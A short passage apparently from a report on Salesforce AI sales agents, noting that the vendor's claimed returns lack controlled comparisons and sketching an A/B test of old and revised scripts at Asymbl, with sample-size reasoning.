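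Salesforce quotes large financial returns, but it doesn't compare reviewed agents with unreviewed ones, or an agent's results before and after a particular change. Asymbl could run an A/B test of the old and revised scripts on new potential customers. At a thousand people a week, a four-week test would put 2,000 in each group. If 10% normally agree to a meeting, that would usually be enough to detect a rise to 13%.
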